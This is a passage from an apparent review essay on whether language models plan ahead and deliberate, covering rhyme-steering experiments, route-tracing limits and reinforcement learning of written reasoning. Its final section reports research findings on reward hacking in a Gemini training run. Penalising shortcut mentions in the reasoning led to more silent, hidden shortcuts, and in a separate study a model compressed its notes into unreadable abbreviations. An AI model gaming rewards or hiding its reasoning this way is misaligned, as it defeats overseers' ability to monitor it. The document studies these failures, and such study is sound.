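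*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported that the Anthropic result held in two small open models. According to a correction in July, the intervention worked in these models at the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and had no effect at the line break. Adding a word's feature immediately before the model writes that word is likely to work even if the model never plans, so the effect is weak evidence of planning.

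Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, followed this up with four models of up to 2.6 billion weights. When Jacopin added the word at the line break, with the whole line still to be written, the model usually used it as the first word of the new line and the rhyme did not change. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without replacement. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Claude result, because the models were far smaller and the tools for finding features were weaker.

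### The case for planning in small models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more generous conclusion, finding signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took its average activity on lines with the new rhyme, subtracted its average on lines with the old one, and added the difference at a single position. In nearly every model, steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui.

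Steering at the last word could work even on a model that doesn't plan ahead, but Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. If the model had written the line to lead up to its rhyme, it should often choose a word with the right sound anyway. For instance, "Bathed in a golden" leads to "light" even without the rest of the poem. All 23 models produced the right sound more often than chance.

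A similar effect appeared in answers to questions. Steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" changed the article in the expected direction in every model. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a", but the two results are compatible because strong steering can reveal a connection that is usually too weak to change the word the model writes.

The couplet results are also easier to reconcile if the model prepares for the rhyme only shortly before reaching it. Maar and colleagues' test requires only that a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, and two or three suitable words at the end can be enough. In one of their examples from Gemma2 9B, the line begins "And stood for years, enduring" for both rhymes, then continues with "every trick" or "sun and rain". In the examples they analysed, two attention heads accounted for most of the effect of steering,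 and these heads mattered mainly towards the end of the line. This resembles Hanna and Ameisen's "in the night" more than a line built towards a chosen ending from its first word.

### How many steps ahead

The number of words between a plan and its goal is a poor measure of how much planning a model does, because a model can hold "rabbit" in its activity for six words without working out six steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a task in which each extra step requires more work.

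A courier stands in a square with several streets leading out of it. Each street passes through the same number of junctions and has no side turnings. The courier gets a list of all the street sections and the name of the junction at the end of one street, and has to name the first junction on the way there. The streets look alike from the square, so no rule of thumb helps. The courier has to trace the route, for example by working back from the destination one junction at a time.

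Xu and colleagues trained each model on streets of one length and gave it only the correct first junction, with no help on the steps in between. The model had to answer at once, without writing anything down. They counted a length as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing:

| Model | Longest street solved |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
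| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after extra training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given examples but no extra training | 7 steps |

Larger models did much better with many streets, but only slightly better with long ones. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. Ye and colleagues' result also suggests that a few layers could handle much longer paths.

The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained on streets of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models that learned the method on five-step streets could handle streets of up to eight. In earlier work, small transformers trained on a mix of easy and hard problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. Easier problems give gradient descent a place to start, as the finished bridge did for Robinson and colleagues' animats.

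### One goal or several

In the carrot couplet, Claude had two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing one let the other determine the line. The base version of Gemma also had two competing tokens for its formula. These cases meet the loose definition of deliberation, because the model produces alternatives and one is selected. But nobody has shown that Claude works out a line for each word and then picks the better line. The first line's sound could activate both words, and the one that fitted the context better could be selected before the model had worked out how the line would lead to it.

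The street task doesn't require a comparison either. Attention in the small transformer followed the path back from the destination, and little of it went to the other streets. The exception was the version with two streets, where Xu and colleagues think the model may follow one street and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the destination.

Some models keep information about answers they don't give. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses a study by Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, which found traces of correct but unused continuations in models' activity on several tasks. The model may have computed where each continuation leads, or it may only represent how the parts of the problem are connected. The researchers' decoder may also have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to change the predicted outcome of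 one continuation and see whether the model switched to another, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban.

The evidence suggests that some language models look ahead to a particular word and choose earlier words to suit it. It is strong for choices such as "an" before "accountant", and fairly strong for whole lines of verse in Claude. In most open models, preparation for a rhyme seems to cover a few words at most, and planning that compares whole continuations has not been demonstrated.

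Size helps models plan, but it isn't enough by itself. In Qwen-3, look-ahead improved steadily with size, and the forward condition appeared before the backward one. But Llama's 70-billion-parameter model made almost no use of the line break, while a Gemma model less than half its size relied on it. Training also matters, since Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions.

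Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning comes late because it is hard to learn. The model needs a way to represent the goal and a separate way to prepare for it in each kind of text. Simpler improvements may reduce the loss faster until a model has spare capacity. They also expect reinforcement learning to create more pressure to plan, because a model that learns from its own writing has to continue from the words it has already chosen, even after a badly chosen "a".

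## Is the written reasoning of language models learned deliberation?

A model that has to answer immediately can trace a route for only a few steps, but a model that writes out its reasoning first gets another forward pass for every token it writes. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write long reasoning before they answer. Much of this text reads like deliberation, because the model tries an idea, finds a fault in it and tries another.

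### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from a *base model*, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer. At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 responses to each.

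A simple program then scored the responses. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning between the right markers. Nothing rewarded checking, backtracking or length, and the team didn't show the model worked examples first. The team also decided against using another neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such scoring models.

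Each response's score depends on how it compares with the other 15:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The correct responses score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If responses that check their arithmetic are correct more often, checking becomes more common, even though it isn't rewarded directly. This outer process generates several candidates and compares them, unlike an ordinary step of gradient descent.

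The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training. In one response it broke off an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again.

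In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. By October 2026, the model had scored 96.4 per cent.

### Propose, promote and act on the page

The number game Countdown gives a short example. The player has to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, using each number once. A model might write something like this invented trace:

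| Text | Step |
|---|---|
| "25 + 3 + 4 = 32" | Proposes a candidate |
| "But that leaves out 30" | Lowers it |
| "Wait, 32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3" | Narrows the next proposals by working back from the target |
| "30 − 25 + 3 = 8" | Proposes another candidate |
| "8 × 4 = 32, and that uses all four" | Raises it |
| "Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4" | Acts |

If the model's written reasoning works the way it reads, it is deliberation, and the model also predicts what each sequence of operations will produce before committing to one. The model writes the candidates one after another, so it doesn't need to hold them all in its internal activity at once. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models often mark a change of approach with "wait" or "alternatively", which makes these changes easy to find.

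The words are only a rough guide to a model's deliberation, though. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained a small model on Countdown. At first the model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it stopped writing these remarks but still rejected candidates, trying one combination after another until one worked.

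### Longer responses

The length of the reasoning is an even poorer guide. Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero's thinking time grew through "intrinsic adaptation", but they also doubled the maximum length of a response, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after 8,200 steps. Length and accuracy both jumped at that point, as the model made good use of the extra tokens its engineers had allowed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the training formula also contributes to the growth in response length. It spreads each response's score evenly over its tokens, so a wrong response of 1,000 tokens with a score of −0.6 gets a penalty of 0.0006 per token, and one of 4,000 tokens with the same score gets a quarter of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, and wrong responses get longer. When Liu and colleagues removed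 this bias, a small model reached similar rewards with much shorter wrong responses.

Rewarding length directly doesn't help either. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers rewarded longer responses from a small model that answers questions about images. The responses grew much longer, but their accuracy barely changed.

### What the base model already did

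Guo and colleagues took R1-Zero as evidence that a model can develop advanced reasoning on its own, given the right incentives. Liu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was new. They gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and counted the responses in which it reflected on its own work, using a keyword search and a second model as judge. The base model already did this fairly often, writing in one response, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

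Reinforcement learning made self-reflective remarks more frequent, but Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reflect most on the hardest questions. But counting reflections can't show that they cause the improvement.

Gandhi and colleagues came closest to testing the cause. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models of about 3 billion weights, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30.

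The researchers looked for four habits in the models' responses: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. The researchers then gave Llama a little extra training on another model's examples of these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama did about as well as Qwen.

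Two controls make this result more convincing. Llama improved just as much when trained on examples that showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers, so the gain didn't come from learning correct solutions. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so extra tokens alone weren't enough.

When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning also made checking and backtracking more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. Their evidence comes from one number game and two small models, and they expect training on other tasks to strengthen other habits.

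### Improvement without "wait"

Kou and colleagues' results seem at first to be a counterexample. They examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never used the word. One of these 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace it.

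Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Base models can be very sensitive to the wording around a question. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69 per cent of MATH-500 when given the bare question and none when given DeepSeek's prompt. Kou and colleagues measured a rise from 16.9 to 76 per cent for the same base model. The two teams tested it under different conditions, but much of that rise could come from recovering an ability that an unsuitable prompt had hidden.

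The models may also check their work using different words, or without putting the check into words at all, as Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen came to do. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of DeepSeek's method in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without ever announcing an "aha moment". So Kou and colleagues' evidence is about where the word comes from, and only indirectly about where the habit of checking comes from.

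The evidence is quite clear that language models learn to write the word "wait" during training. The developers of OLMo-3 released copies of their model from every stage of training. After its initial training on ordinary text, the model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After a middle stage whose data included written reasoning, the rate was 4.03. Reinforcement learning later raised it from about 5 to almost 13. Fourteen other models did not use the word before they were trained on reasoning traces, and 13 of them used it afterwards. Kou and colleagues can trace the change only to a stage of training, not to particular documents.

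### One attempt or a thousand

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make a stronger claim, about ability and not just style. They gave models many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

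1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one attempt, the trained models did better. With many attempts, the base models overtook them.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 5 per cent. With 100 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

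Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base model limits how the trained models can reason. Learning from a stronger model's responses, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

One weakness of the measure is that a model given many attempts can find the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 tries. Luck is a less plausible explanation for success on programming problems, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

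Whether a response is "already among the responses" is also a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle a base model could produce any proof. The practical question is whether training can find the right response. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses contains a success about 0.16 per cent of the time. In nearly every group, all the rewards are equal, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing about solving the problem.

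Easier problems could help a model learn to solve harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. If so, the limit Yue and colleagues found applies to the training methods they studied, and longer training on well-chosen problems could overcome it.

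Even if the limit held, the training would still matter for deliberation. Someone with 1,000 attempts from a base model needs a way to pick out the correct one, and these tests use the answer key for that. A trained model has to produce a good answer on its first submission. It may do so by judging its candidates better, or by generating better candidates so that less judging is needed. Yue and colleagues' measure can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it scores only the final answers.

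### Learning from other people's second thoughts

The base models' habits most likely come from text in which people recorded their own deliberation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of Guo and colleagues' paper, supports this. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books with a lot of mathematics and code, and the developers think this included many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The developers say this exposure let the base model generate plausible candidates from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

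Most people publish their solutions without their failed attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. Gandhi and colleagues had a model examine 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and checking were rare even there. A base model is therefore trained on few examples of deliberation, and reinforcement learning can make deliberation much more common than it is in human writing. This would explain a finding in *From Emergence to Control* (2025) that a small base model seldom reflects on its work, even though its internal activity differs between reflective passages and others.

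Gandhi and colleagues tested the effect of such text directly. They collected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and others that showed almost none, and had a model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when the text showed the habits, but improved little when it didn't.

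If language models' written reasoning comes from people, it is weak evidence that an outer process tends to invent deliberation without examples. The network that plays Sokoban is better evidence, because it was trained without examples of anyone solving a puzzle. Language models are more like Dennett's Gregorian creatures, which use tools that others made, or like people as Cecilia Heyes describes them.

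A model can also copy the signs of deliberation without its function. Kou and colleagues quote a response from OLMo-3 that uses "wait" 36 times, including once to state that "2 is 2/1". Training on human text makes such phrases more likely wherever people would write them. Reinforcement learning makes them more likely only if they tend to appear with correct answers. But it rewards the whole response, so a useless phrase can become more common along with a useful one.

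Testing whether reinforcement learning alone could produce these habits would require removing all recorded deliberation from a model's original training text. Gandhi and colleagues' second set is only a small step in this direction, because Llama had already learned from ordinary text that contained some deliberation.

### Does the text do the work?

A model might reach an answer internally and then write reasoning that leads to it. This is unlikely to fully explain the reasoning written for hard problems, because many of them need far more steps than models managed without writing in Xu and colleagues' street task. Gandhi and colleagues' filler-text experiment supports this, since Llama gained nothing from extra tokens that contained no reasoning.

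Kou and colleagues review several other tests that suggest parts of the text matter little. When researchers prevented trained models from writing words such as "wait", accuracy hardly fell. Many steps had little or no effect on the answer, and reflections that came after a model had reached an answer mostly confirmed it. However, a 2026 study with probes found that changes of direction in the text tend to occur where the model's internal estimate of the answer shifts. A word such as "wait" may therefore mark a shift that has already happened inside the model, which would explain why blocking the word barely affects accuracy.

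Kou and colleagues' own test edits the reasoning. They take a series of correct steps and make a second copy with one arithmetic mistake. The model continues both, and they record whether it writes "wait", "actually" or a similar word within two sentences. Two numbers from signal detection theory summarise the results:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is how often the word follows a mistake, F is how often it follows correct steps, and z converts each rate to a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means the word separates mistakes from correct steps more reliably. A lower c means the model writes the word more readily after both mistakes and correct steps.

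Suppose a model writes a word like "wait" after 30 per cent of mistakes and 10 per cent of correct steps. Its sensitivity (d′) is about 0.76 and its criterion (c) is 0.90. If training raises the rates to 70 and 30 per cent, d′ rises to 1.05 and c falls to 0. Reinforcement learning changed OLMo-3 in this way: its use of "wait" became better at distinguishing mistakes from correct steps, but the model also wrote the word more often after correct steps.

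So the model responds to the content of its earlier text. The test records only whether the word appears, so it doesn't show that this response leads to a better answer. A test closer to Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban network would change the verdict on one candidate, say from "too high" to "correct", and check whether the model adopted that candidate or worked out the sum again.

### Penalising the words

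Training can also change the text without improving the behaviour it describes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports an accidental case at Google. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to collect the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

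Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run.

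If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and open ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. On that estimate, the penalty slightly reduced the shortcuts that the model discussed, but the number of silent ones rose by more. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

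The model evidently didn't need to write about a shortcut in order to choose it. But that choice may take only a few steps, which can fit within the network's layers, whereas a long calculation has to store its intermediate results somewhere. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to keep track of a series of coin flips and was penalised for long reasoning. The model kept writing notes, but shortened them into abbreviations that people could no longer reliably read.
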